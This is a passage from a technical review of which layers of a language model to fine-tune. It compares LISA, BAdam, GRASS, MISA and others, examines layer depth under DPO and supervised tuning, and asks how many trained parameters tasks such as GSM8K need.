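The text defines K as the number of updates between draws and gives 122 as the length of the longest run. In the first row, K is 122, so LISA draws once and trains the same random pair of layers throughout. The original table calls K a "sampling frequency", which could be misread as the number of draws.

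A separate experiment supports this reading. Pan and colleagues ran LISA on Llama-2-7B three times, each time with a different random draw of layers that stayed fixed throughout training. These runs scored 4.62, 4.60 and 4.67, while ordinary LISA scored 4.94. The single-draw run in the ablation scored 4.64, almost exactly the average of the three fixed-layer runs.

Switching layers thus added about 0.3 points, and all three fixed draws fell short. Most of that gain already appears in the second row of the table, where a run reaches only about nine layers. Going from nine layers to 25 added 0.03 points, far too little to distinguish from noise.

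The fixed runs may be the more surprising result. Training two randomly chosen layers, together with the embedding and head, recovered 90% to 95% of full tuning's gain on MT-Bench and beat LoRA applied to every layer. On TinyLlama, the single-draw run scored 2.26, slightly above full tuning. These results make it hard to claim that instruction tuning needs carefully chosen layers, at least for what MT-Bench measures. But much of the gain may have come from the embedding and head, which contain 262 million weights in Llama-2-7B and were trained at every step. Pan and colleagues measured the memory needed to train those two parts alone, but give no MT-Bench score for such a run. If it also scored about 4.6, the random layers would have contributed almost nothing.

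A larger training task seems to need more active layers. Two layers per draw were enough for Alpaca-GPT4. When Pan and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and then tuned it on GSM8K, LISA needed eight layers per draw to match full training. It outperformed full training with 16, half the layers in the network.

### Why taking turns might beat full tuning

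Pan and colleagues suggest that LISA acts as a regulariser, limiting how closely the model can fit the peculiarities of its training data. They compare it to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Because only a few layers can change at each step, training is less likely to overwrite what the model already does well.

Llama-2-70B's writing scores fit this explanation. Full tuning lowered them from 7.77 to 6.45, while LISA raised them to 8.18. Luo and colleagues found something similar when they trained Llama 3-8B with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Updating one block at a time gave a much better MT-Bench score than updating the whole model, although the training losses were almost the same. They suspect that the model keeps more of its pretrained knowledge when each batch changes only one block.

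Regularisation would also explain why the advantage disappears on GSM8K. Limiting how much the model changes helps when the data contain little that is new to it, as in a few hundred steps of training on conversations, but hinders learning when the model needs to acquire a skill.

A weak full-tuning baseline could produce part of the same pattern. Pan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate between 0.000005 and 0.0003, and the lowest value worked best for full tuning on every model with at least 1 billion weights, so an even lower one might have been better. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, full tuning of Llama-2-7B averaged 4.76 on MT-Bench over three passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, and 4.90 at a tenth of that rate. BAdam fell from 4.96 to 4.81 with the same change, which put full tuning ahead. On Llama 3-8B, however, BAdam kept a clear lead at the lower rate, scoring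 6.67 after three passes against 6.29 for full tuning and 5.46 for the base model.

Theory offers LISA only limited support. Pan and colleagues give a theorem stating that LISA's average loss, with a penalty on the size of the weights, approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The theorem assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region, that the gradients are bounded, and that the loss is convex, so that it has no local minimum worse than the best one. A transformer's loss is not convex. The guarantee also applies to long runs, in which every layer eventually gets many turns, so it doesn't cover a run of 12 draws that leaves almost half the layers untrained. And because it concerns the training loss, it could not explain a better MT-Bench score.

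### Visiting every layer in turn

BAdam trains every part of the model in turn, instead of sampling layers at random as LISA does. Luo and colleagues divide the model into blocks, usually one per transformer layer, and train each block for K Adam steps before moving to the next. After the last block, the cycle starts again. This is block coordinate descent, an old optimisation method that improves one group of variables at a time while holding the others at their latest values.

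When a block's turn ends, BAdam deletes Adam's running averages for it, because they will be out of date by the time the block trains again. BAdam therefore needs about $2M + 16M/D$ gigabytes of memory, excluding activations, for a model with $M$ billion weights in $D$ equal blocks. It trained Llama 3-8B on a single 24 GB graphics card, while ordinary Adam would have needed more than 144 GB.

BAdam also has a speed advantage that LISA cannot match, because BAdam's backward pass can stop at the active block, which is on average halfway through the network over a full cycle. One pass over Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 3-8B took BAdam 1.74 hours of backward computation, compared with 3.20 hours for LoRA.

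The training loss fell at about the same speed whether Luo and colleagues updated the blocks from input to output, from output to input or in random order. Values of K from 10 to 200 also gave similar results, though the best value varied between models. The order would matter more if late layers had to adapt to earlier ones that had already changed, or the reverse. With repeated cycles, each block is updated again after all the others have changed.

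*HiFT* (2024) applies the same idea but switches layers more often. It divides the layers into groups and trains one group per step, in ascending, descending or random order.

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed in *Omni-Masked Gradient Descent* that because LISA draws layers independently, its errors accumulate instead of cancelling. One layer may come up three times in a row while another waits. Their method draws layers without replacement, so none repeats until all have been trained. With two of 32 layers drawn at a time, 16 draws cover every layer exactly once, whereas 16 independent draws would miss 36% of the layers on average. The full method also pairs every group of weights with every training example once per cycle.

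Yang and colleagues prove that their method brings the gradient's size below a target $\epsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to at most $1/\epsilon^3$, compared with the usual $1/\epsilon^4$ for gradient descent on randomly sampled data. Halving the target multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 16. The proof allows a non-convex loss, but it covers plain gradient descent, not Adam. They tested the without-replacement version of LISA on image classifiers, RoBERTa and the pretraining of GPT-2, so its value for instruction tuning is still unknown. Drawing without replacement should help most in short runs, where independent draws leave the most layers untouched.

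Luo and colleagues prove that each cycle of BAdam lowers the loss, but their proof assumes that every gradient is computed from the complete dataset, while real training uses small batches. Liu and colleagues extend the analysis to small batches, Adam and several updates per block, for a method that samples blocks by importance.

### Informed sampling against uniform sampling

If layers differ in importance, sampling the important ones more often should improve on LISA. LISA's successors measure importance in several ways. *Outlier-weighed Layerwise Sampling for LLM Fine-tuning* (2024) scores each weight's effect on the layer's output by multiplying the weight's absolute value by the size of the input it acts on. Layers with a larger share of unusually high scores are sampled with higher probability. These probabilities depend on the pretrained model and stay the same throughout the run.

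GRASS updates its probabilities as training proceeds. It first runs 150 steps without changing any weights, to measure the gradient in every layer. For layer $\ell$, with $N_\ell$ weights and gradient $g_t^{(\ell)}$ at step $t$, it computes

$$m_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{\lVert g_t^{(\ell)} \rVert_2^2}{N_\ell}}, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{\exp(m_\ell/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(m_i/\tau)}$$

A low temperature $\tau$ favours the layers with the largest gradients, and a very high temperature makes all layers equally likely to be chosen. GRASS then trains a few layers at a time and updates their scores from the new gradients, while frozen layers keep their old scores. A layer with a low early score may therefore keep that score for a long time.

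Tian and colleagues compared this method with LISA and with a version of GRASS that kept its initial probabilities throughout training. They reported average accuracy on six arithmetic tests.

| Model | Full tuning | LISA (uniform) | GRASS, initial probabilities kept | GRASS, probabilities updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 33.48 | 33.63 | 30.69 | 34.22 |
| Gemma-2B | 60.16 | 56.46 | 59.00 | 60.65 |
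| Llama-2-7B | 60.46 | 56.57 | 56.59 | 59.59 |

Choosing layers by their gradients at the start gave no consistent benefit. It was 3 points worse than uniform sampling on TinyLlama, 2.5 points better on Gemma and level on Llama-2-7B. Updating the sampling probabilities helped on all three models. Results from three random seeds differed by less than a quarter of a point, so the improvement over LISA is not due to chance.

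GRASS's advantage may owe less to the choice of layers than the table suggests. One of the six tests, AQuA, is multiple-choice with five options, and even the fully tuned Llama-2-7B scored only 18.9% on it, about what guessing would give. AQuA accounts for more than half of the 3-point gain from updating the probabilities on that model. Without it, the model's averages would be 68.8 for full tuning, 66.8 for GRASS, 65.1 for GRASS with fixed probabilities and 63.9 for LISA. Fixed probabilities would then do somewhat better than uniform ones, and updating them would add less.

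Other settings had effects as large as the sampling method. With two layers active on Llama-2-7B, GRASS's average ranged from 57.1 to 59.6 depending on how often it drew new layers. At the best interval for two layers, activating eight instead raised the average to 62.3, above full tuning. The main experiments in *GRASS* don't include a direct test of informed sampling, which would run the same code with a very high temperature so that every layer is equally likely and nothing else changes.

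The differences were smaller on eight commonsense question sets. Llama-2-7B averaged 75.1% with LISA, 75.6% with outlier-weighted sampling and 76.3% with GRASS, compared with 77.8% for full tuning. IST, which uses reinforcement learning during training to estimate each layer's importance, scored 75.5%.

MISA, the method of Liu and colleagues, samples single weight matrices instead of whole layers. They argue that a single small update to a block of weights lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the squared norm of the block's gradient. On this argument alone, one would always train the block with the largest gradient. They criticise BlockLLM, an earlier method, for coming close to this by returning to the same few blocks. MISA adds a penalty for departing from uniform sampling, which leads to probabilities of the same exponential form as those in GRASS.

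Liu and colleagues tested it on commonsense questions with Llama 3-8B.

| Method | Memory | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full tuning | 150.5 GB | 86.7% |
| MISA, 3% of weights at a time | 34.4 GB | 86.6% |
| LISA | 56.3 GB | 85.9% |
| MISA, 1% of weights at a time | 30.7 GB | 85.4% |
| BAdam | 34.1 GB | 84.8% |
| LoRA | 35.7 GB | 82.5% |

The 3% version of MISA nearly equalled full tuning and used much less memory than LISA. It beat LISA by 0.7 points, the same margin Yao and colleagues found for importance-based selection over random layers. But MISA also differs from LISA in block size and in freezing the embedding and head, so the table doesn't show how much of the lead comes from informed sampling. Reducing the active share from 3% to 1% lowered the score by 1.2 points, more than the 3% version's lead over LISA.

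Informed sampling probably helps a little on arithmetic and commonsense questions. It has less room to improve instruction following, where uniform sampling already matches or beats full tuning on MT-Bench. Its value may also depend on the training objective. *When Gradient Importance Lies* found fairly even gradients under GRPO, and with gradients that even, the GRASS and MISA formulas both give nearly uniform sampling.

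## Do preference tuning and supervised tuning need different layers?

The evidence for the middle layers comes from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference optimisation could behave differently, and two DPO experiments from 2025 gave conflicting results. In one, training the first layers produced large gains and training the last layers produced very small ones, while in the other, training the last third of the layers worked best.

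The DPO loss itself gives a reason to expect some difference from SFT. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\right)\right]$$

where $m$ is the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. The first term in the inner brackets is what SFT on the chosen answer would use, and the second is the same thing for the rejected answer. If both answers push a weight the same way, the terms cancel. SFT can lower its loss by teaching the last layers the usual length, format and tone of an answer. DPO gains little from this if the two answers already share a format. It has to change whatever separates them, which may depend on how earlier layers interpret the prompt.

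The effect probably varies with the data. *Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* analyses gradients and links complex prompts mainly to updates in the early layers, and uncertainty about which answer is better to updates in the later ones. The best layers to tune might therefore differ between a dataset of difficult prompts and one of nearly tied answers.

### Large gains from the first layers

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied SFT to the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B using the UltraChat-200k conversations. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of answers graded by AI, training only the first one or three layers or only the last one or three.

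The paper's evaluations used MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard calculate win rates in the same way, but AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers. The first and last rows below come from the same paper's main results.

| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
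|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 3.06% | 2.79% | 3.60% | 6.99 |
| Last one | 4.03% | 4.87% | 8.20% | 5.67 |
| Last three | 4.05% | 4.96% | 10.40% | 6.32 |
| First one | 14.94% | 13.93% | 24.80% | 7.37 |
| First three | 16.38% | 15.51% | 25.30% | 7.40 |
| All | 20.16% | 15.02% | 26.20% | 7.66 |

Training only the first layer recovered 69% of full DPO's gain in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and 94% of its gain on Arena-Hard. Training only the last three layers recovered 6% and 30%, respectively. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so its win rates have standard errors of around one point, and the gap between training the first layer and training the last three is far too large to be noise.

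Something seems to have gone wrong in the late-layer runs, since both ended with lower MT-Bench scores than the SFT model they started from. The scores for the SFT and fully tuned models are first-turn scores, and the others probably are too. Too high a learning rate could have caused the drop. All four partial runs used a learning rate of 0.000005 and a β of 0.01, whereas Zhu and colleagues picked the best of several settings for full DPO.

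In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, cutting the learning rate to a tenth at the same β raised full DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.1% to 25.2%. For LoRA at rank 8, the same cut lowered it from 22.0% to 4.3%. The first and last layers may therefore need different learning rates.

A better learning rate probably would not close the whole gap. When Jin and colleagues lowered the rate for late layers in supervised training, it helped only slightly. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) found the same result in a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, where full DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 2.8% to 11.4%. Training only the first layer gave 9.5%, and training the first three gave 9.2%. Training only the last layer gave 3.5%, and training the last three gave 1.9%. Neither paper tried the middle layers.

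### Adding a layer at the start

Zhu and colleagues built a tuning method on this result. They copied the model's first layer, set the output matrices of its attention and feed-forward parts to zero, and inserted the copy in front of the original. The new layer therefore adds nothing to the residual stream at first, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when DPO begins. They then trained only the new layer.

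| Method on Qwen2.5-7B | Trained weights | Time | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | 5.42% | 3.59% | 8.30% | 7.43 |
| Full DPO | 7,264 million | 3 h 35 min | 25.20% | 20.92% | 45.50% | 8.21 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 19 million | 1 h 50 min | 22.04% | 18.64% | 41.50% | 8.16 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 308 million | 1 h 50 min | 24.97% | 19.22% | 42.50% | 8.42 |
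| Added early layer | 222 million | 50 min | 25.74% | 25.83% | 45.10% | 8.21 |

The added layer roughly matched full DPO here and on three other models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. However, the paper's best full-DPO run, with a β of 0.005, scored higher than the full-DPO row, reaching 26.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.7% on Arena-Hard. The added layer recovered 94% of that run's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 96% on Arena-Hard.

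The added layer did much worse on the second turn of MT-Bench, where the model has to follow up on its first answer. Full DPO raised the score from 7.01 to 7.80, while the added layer lowered it to 6.70. Zhu and colleagues blame the training data, which contain only single-turn conversations. But full DPO improved with the same data, so the data cannot be the whole explanation. A second pass of SFT on multi-turn conversations before DPO mostly fixed the problem, with the score rising from 7.20 before DPO to 7.39 after it.

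These experiments show that a change at the very start of the network can be enough for DPO. They don't show that an added layer has to go there, because no run inserted one in the middle or at the end.

### The case for the last third

In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Zhang and Dong (2025) expected tuning the early third of a network's layers to improve grammar, the middle third logic, and the late third factual accuracy and reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with DPO, applying LoRA to the attention matrices in one third of the layers at a time. The preference data came from HH-RLHF, in which people chose between two chatbot answers.

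DeepSeek-R1 judged each model's answers against those of a model with LoRA in every layer. It made about 500 comparisons per model in each of four categories. The table combines the results for both models and shows the percentages won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Grammar and fluency | Coherence and logic | Relevance and instruction following | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third against all layers | 67 / 15 | 45 / 42 | 8 / 7 | 17 / 15 |
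| Middle third against all layers | 67 / 14 | 42 / 46 | 8 / 7 | 18 / 14 |
| Last third against all layers | 73 / 10 | 49 / 39 | 10 / 6 | 19 / 12 |
| All layers against untuned | 72 / 10 | 38 / 50 | 10 / 5 | 18 / 15 |

The last third had the widest margin in every category, except that the first third matched its 14-point lead in coherence on Qwen. The last third's leads in coherence and factuality were significant on Qwen but small enough to be due to chance on Llama.

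The fluency gains seem too large to be real. Training all layers beat the untuned model by 62 points, and training any third of the layers beat training all of them by 52 to 63. Two chat models that already wrote fluently would have had to improve enormously, and then by about as much again when fewer layers were trained. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek-R1, the judge, favoured the answer in one position. The paper does not describe swapping the order of the answers to correct for this.

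The coherence result has another problem. DPO in all layers made the models less coherent, so the untuned models beat it by 12 points, while DPO in only the last third of layers beat it by 10. By this measure, the supposed best method did slightly worse than no tuning.

### Where the disagreement comes from

| | Zhu and colleagues | Zhang and Dong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT only | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat |
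| What is trained | All weights in the chosen layers | LoRA in the attention matrices |
| Choice of layers | First or last one or three of 32 | First, middle or last third |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 for all four runs | Not given |
| Judge | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Answers compared with | A fixed reference model's | Those of the model with LoRA in all layers |

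The starting model is the most likely cause. Zhu and colleagues' SFT model won only 3% of AlpacaEval comparisons, which left DPO a lot to improve. Zhang and Dong started from models that their developers had already tuned for chat. Further DPO on an older dataset could easily make those models worse, in which case training the layers that learn least gives the best results.

A small experiment in a later version of *Hierarchical Alignment* shows this. Zhang and Dong trained Qwen2.5-7B on another preference dataset, HelpSteer2, and a judge model rated the answers. The untuned model scored 3.07. DPO lowered the score to 2.90 when all layers were trained and to 2.88 when only the middle third was. Training only the last third gave 3.05, but the training loss barely moved from its starting value. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, as training the last third tied the untuned model and the other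 choices scored lower.

"Late" also covers different depths in the two papers. The last three layers of Llama are 9% of its depth, less than a third of what Zhang and Dong trained. DeepMind trained only the last 20% to 40% of its early RLHF systems, and these did learn from human preferences.

The later version of *Hierarchical Alignment* compares layer depths in more detail. Zhang and Dong trained LoRA in overlapping blocks of nine layers in Qwen2.5-7B and eleven in Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 HH-RLHF pairs and three random seeds. They measured the DPO loss on held-out pairs. Before training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so the loss is exactly $\ln 2$ (about 0.6931). The recovery fractions below are each block's reduction in loss divided by the reduction from LoRA in all layers.

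| Qwen layers (of 28) | Loss | Recovery | Llama layers (of 32) | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.6919 | 7% | 1–11 | 0.6699 | 60% |
| 4–12 | 0.6894 | 20% | 4–14 | 0.6584 | 90% |
| 7–15 | 0.6846 | 45% | 7–17 | 0.6559 | 97% |
| 10–18 | 0.6799 | 70% | 10–20 | 0.6582 | 91% |
| 11–19 | 0.6769 | 85% | 12–22 | 0.6627 | 79% |
| 14–22 | 0.6753 | 94% | 15–25 | 0.6725 | 53% |
| 17–25 | 0.6811 | 64% | 18–28 | 0.6822 | 28% |
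| 20–28 | 0.6854 | 41% | 22–32 | 0.6817 | 30% |
| All | 0.6742 | 100% | All | 0.6546 | 100% |

In both models the best block was in or near the middle, and the last block recovered less than half of the reduction. On Llama, the first block did twice as well as the last, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' result on the same model family. On Qwen, the last block did better than the first. These differences were much larger than the variation in loss between seeds, so part of the disagreement over early layers seems to come from differences between the models.

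The poor result from tuning Qwen's early layers may also depend on using LoRA. Zhu and colleagues' added layer worked well at the start of Qwen2.5-7B, but it had 222 million trained weights, including a complete feed-forward part. Zhang and Dong's blocks in the same model had about 3 million, all in attention.

Apart from Qwen's first layers, these results look much like those for supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, where the middle layers also did well and the last ones often did badly. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares layers without restricting training, by copying internal vectors from a DPO-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base version one layer at a time. The middle layers had the largest effect on preferences. So far there is little sign that DPO needs different layers from the other objectives.

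However, a lower DPO loss did not make the answers much better. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama's raw win rate was 5.8% before training, 7.6% after training the middle third of its layers and 7.5% after training all of them, with standard errors of about 0.9 points. The loss shows which layers are easiest to train to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, but training those layers may not improve the model's answers the most.

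### Reward models and continued pretraining

Reward models also learn from pairs of answers, but little research has tested which of their layers need tuning. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Sarah Pan (2025) froze the early layers of small BERT-style models and trained the later ones with a variant of LoRA. The versions with 400 million weights picked the better answer 91% of the time on reasoning and 89% on safety. Pan tried freezing different numbers of layers but left comparing the separate techniques to future work.

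*reward-lens* (2026) found that in a trained 8-billion-parameter reward model, the score gap between better and worse answers reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. This shows that the score becomes readable in late layers, but earlier layers may have done the computation it depends on. For image generators, *DiT-Reward* (2026) found that training the whole network, instead of only a small scoring head on top, added 5 to 10 points of accuracy.

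Continued pretraining uses the same next-token loss as SFT, but on ordinary text instead of example answers. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B-Base on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text. On C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, it scored 29.4% when they trained the early half of its layers, 26.6% when they trained all layers and 25.4% when they trained the late half. On CMMLU, a similar test, the corresponding scores were 28.3%, 25.1% and 25.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so only the early-half model clearly beat guessing on these tests. The comparison omits the model's scores before training, so the early-half model may have learned more Chinese or only forgotten less.

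### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would start from one SFT-only model and one set of preference pairs, and run DPO on equal-sized blocks of layers at several depths, including the middle. It would train each block both fully and with LoRA, with a separate learning-rate search and several seeds for each. The judge would see each pair of answers in both orders. The comparison would also include the starting model, to show whether the best block had improved on it or had only changed it less than the others did.

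Repeating the runs from a model that had already been preference-tuned would test the most likely explanation for the disagreement. If tuning the last layers worked well only from that starting point, and only when DPO made the other versions worse, Zhang and Dong's original result would be weak evidence about where preferences are best learned.

Comparing DPO with SFT requires another set of runs that trains the same blocks of the same model with SFT on only the chosen answers. Both methods would then use the same prompts and good answers, so any difference in which depth works best would have to come from the training objective. None of the experiments described here includes this comparison.

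## Is it the position of the layers or the number of trained parameters?

Comparing equal-sized blocks of layers at several depths keeps the number of trained weights constant, which many experiments on partial training don't do. Training eight layers instead of two gives the model four times as many adjustable weights and six more places where its computation can change, and either could explain a better score.

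Training the same number of layers at different depths avoids that problem but changes other things, including the effect of each training step. If a weight matrix with input $x$ changes by $\Delta W$, its output changes by $\Delta W x$, so the same $\Delta W$ has less effect where $x$ is small. *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the size of these inputs rises with depth in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. A single learning rate may therefore be too low for early layers or too high for late ones, and the resulting difference can look like an effect of position.

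The depth of a change also determines how much computation the model can still do with it. Jin and colleagues showed this with Ouro-1.4B, which runs its layers repeatedly. After two loops, the model could follow 4.2 lines of a program when a small trained addition was applied at layer 20 in every loop, and 7.1 lines when it was applied at layer 6. The number of trained weights was the same in both cases.

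When a method switches which layers it trains during a run, it trains more parameters over the whole run than at any one time. In Pan and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, picking a new random pair of layers to train every five steps gave a higher MT-Bench score than keeping the same pair throughout. Both runs trained 405 million weights in the transformer layers at a time, but the changing pairs covered about 5.1 billion over the whole run. Both runs trained two layers at each of about 122 steps, so the total amount of updating was the same. The higher score could have come from training more weights or from training layers at more depths.

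### How many weights a task needs

If a few layers already have more weights than the task needs, the number of weights cannot explain why tuning only those layers falls short of full tuning. To find how many weights are enough, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, searching for the best learning rate in each condition. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA followed nearly the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks followed it at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks soonest, as if they had run out of capacity.

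Thinking Machines Lab roughly estimates how much a network can store from earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. Memorising a text dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. One layer of Llama-2-7B has 202 million weights, as many as rank-81 LoRA in every layer, and could store about 405 million bits. If the answers in Alpaca-GPT4 averaged 200 tokens, its 52,000 examples would need about 10 million bits, roughly a fortieth of what that layer could store.

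A large caveat to this estimate is that the 2-bit figure describes networks trained for a long time on synthetic data. It is also a storage limit, and it doesn't show that training any particular layer can reach that limit. Still, a shortage of weights is unlikely to be the reason if one or two fully trained layers fail on an ordinary instruction dataset.

Pan and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on 1.5 billion tokens, which could require storing up to 1.5 billion bits. Two layers can hold about 0.8 billion bits, but a long LISA run trains all 32 layers, a few at a time, and together they can hold about 13 billion. Limited storage therefore does not explain why LISA needed eight active layers to match full training in that experiment. A more likely reason is that the model learns more slowly with only two active layers.

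Reinforcement learning should need much less room. In the experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics. The explanation starts from the policy gradient for one attempt, $G = S \cdot A$, where $S$ depends on the text the model wrote and $A$ is the advantage. Only $A$ depends on the reward function $R$, so

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

The left side is the information that the gradient carries about the reward, and $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, $H(A)$ is about one bit per attempt, regardless of the answer's length, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most about 320,000 bits. By comparison, rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights.

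A preference label carries at most one bit, because it only records which of two answers is better. Zhang and Dong's 10,000 training pairs supplied at most 10,000 bits about people's preferences, while each block of layers they trained in Qwen2.5-7B had about 3 million weights. Yet the blocks recovered from 7% to 94% of the reduction in DPO loss. Since every block had the same number of weights, and far more weights than there were bits to learn, the difference must come from position or from something that varies with position, such as the best learning rate.

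Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small the number can get. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds to each weight matrix the change

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions in the original matrix and stay fixed, as do the random matrices $P_i$. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which several weight matrices can share. The researchers tried seven learning rates at each size and averaged the results over three seeds.

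Training 13 parameters with GRPO on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. With SFT, training the same numbers of parameters raised accuracy to only 83% and 84%. The table shows results from a second experiment, which used GRPO to train the same model on harder mathematics. The average covers six benchmarks, including the two shown.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six | Recovery fraction |
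|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 40.3 | – |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 54.6 | 96% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 100% |

The untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second, which used a different set-up. Much of the 15-point gain from 13 parameters may therefore come from learning the expected answer format, or from writing longer answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style. The gains on harder problems are more impressive, but the result depends on the model. Llama needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen and barely improved with fewer than five.

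We can't learn much about position from these results, because TinyLoRA changes matrices throughout the network. With 196 parameters, it trains one for each weight matrix in Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. But the results do change how to interpret the single-layer experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A whole layer of a model this size has over 200 million weights, far more than the task seems to need, so it makes sense that training one can recover most of the gain from GRPO. It is surprising that some layers recover so much less, even though they have just as many weights.

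Some supervised results also suggest that the number of trained weights often isn't what limits performance. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), rank-16 LoRA in a selected half of the layers beat LoRA in every layer on all eight models tested, by 0.2 to 1.9 points after training on 5,000 examples. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* reports gains for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with half the trained weights. If these models had been limited by too few trained weights, halving the number should have lowered their scores.

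### The same number of weights in different places

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, fixed the number of trained weights and varied which ones they trained. In the matrix $BA$ that LoRA adds to the weights, they froze $A$ at its random starting values and trained a small number of the entries in $B$. They either drew these entries at random from the whole network or picked those with the largest gradients before training. They measured gradient size either as the magnitude of the average gradient, which favours entries that different examples push the same way, or as the average squared gradient.

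The table shows accuracy after GRPO. The first row trained 10,000 entries and the others 50,000, less than 0.2% of the entries in $B$.

| Model and test | Untrained | Random | Average gradient | Squared gradient | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 62.1 | 62.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 50.6 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.6 |
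| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

On the Qwen base models, training random entries achieved almost nothing, while training the same number of chosen entries roughly matched full LoRA. Random entries still failed on Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA scaling factors from 32 to 4,096, so small updates are probably not the cause. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, however, training random entries did nearly as well as full LoRA on MATH-500.

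Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the failures to the direction of the gradients. On MATH, SFT gradients from successive steps pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.85, so almost every weight kept moving the same way. Under GRPO the similarities were near zero, and most weights moved back and forth. But on GSM8K the similarity for Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO was 0.41, and 78% of the gradient accumulated instead of cancelling. Training random entries failed there too, so cancellation cannot be the whole reason.

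Choosing entries at random did better under SFT, but the test was easy to pass because full LoRA sometimes gained little. After training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, full LoRA raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven multiple-choice tests only from 70.9% to 71.5%, while random entries reached 71.1%. The comparison is clearest on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where full LoRA gained 9.4 points and random entries gained 8.6.

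Training 50,000 random entries failed under GRPO, although training 13 TinyLoRA parameters worked. One reason is that each TinyLoRA parameter shifts whole matrices along their strongest directions, while a single entry of $B$ affects only one output of one matrix. Another is that Morris and colleagues started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. The number of trained parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much training can change a model, especially when comparing different methods.

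In the base Qwen models, 70% to 98% of the entries picked by average gradient were in the first five layers. The experiment varied both the layers and the individual entries within them, so it can't isolate the effect of layer position. Choosing entries at random from only the first five layers would show whether position alone was enough. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, most of the chosen entries were in middle and late layers, so the answer also depends on the starting model.

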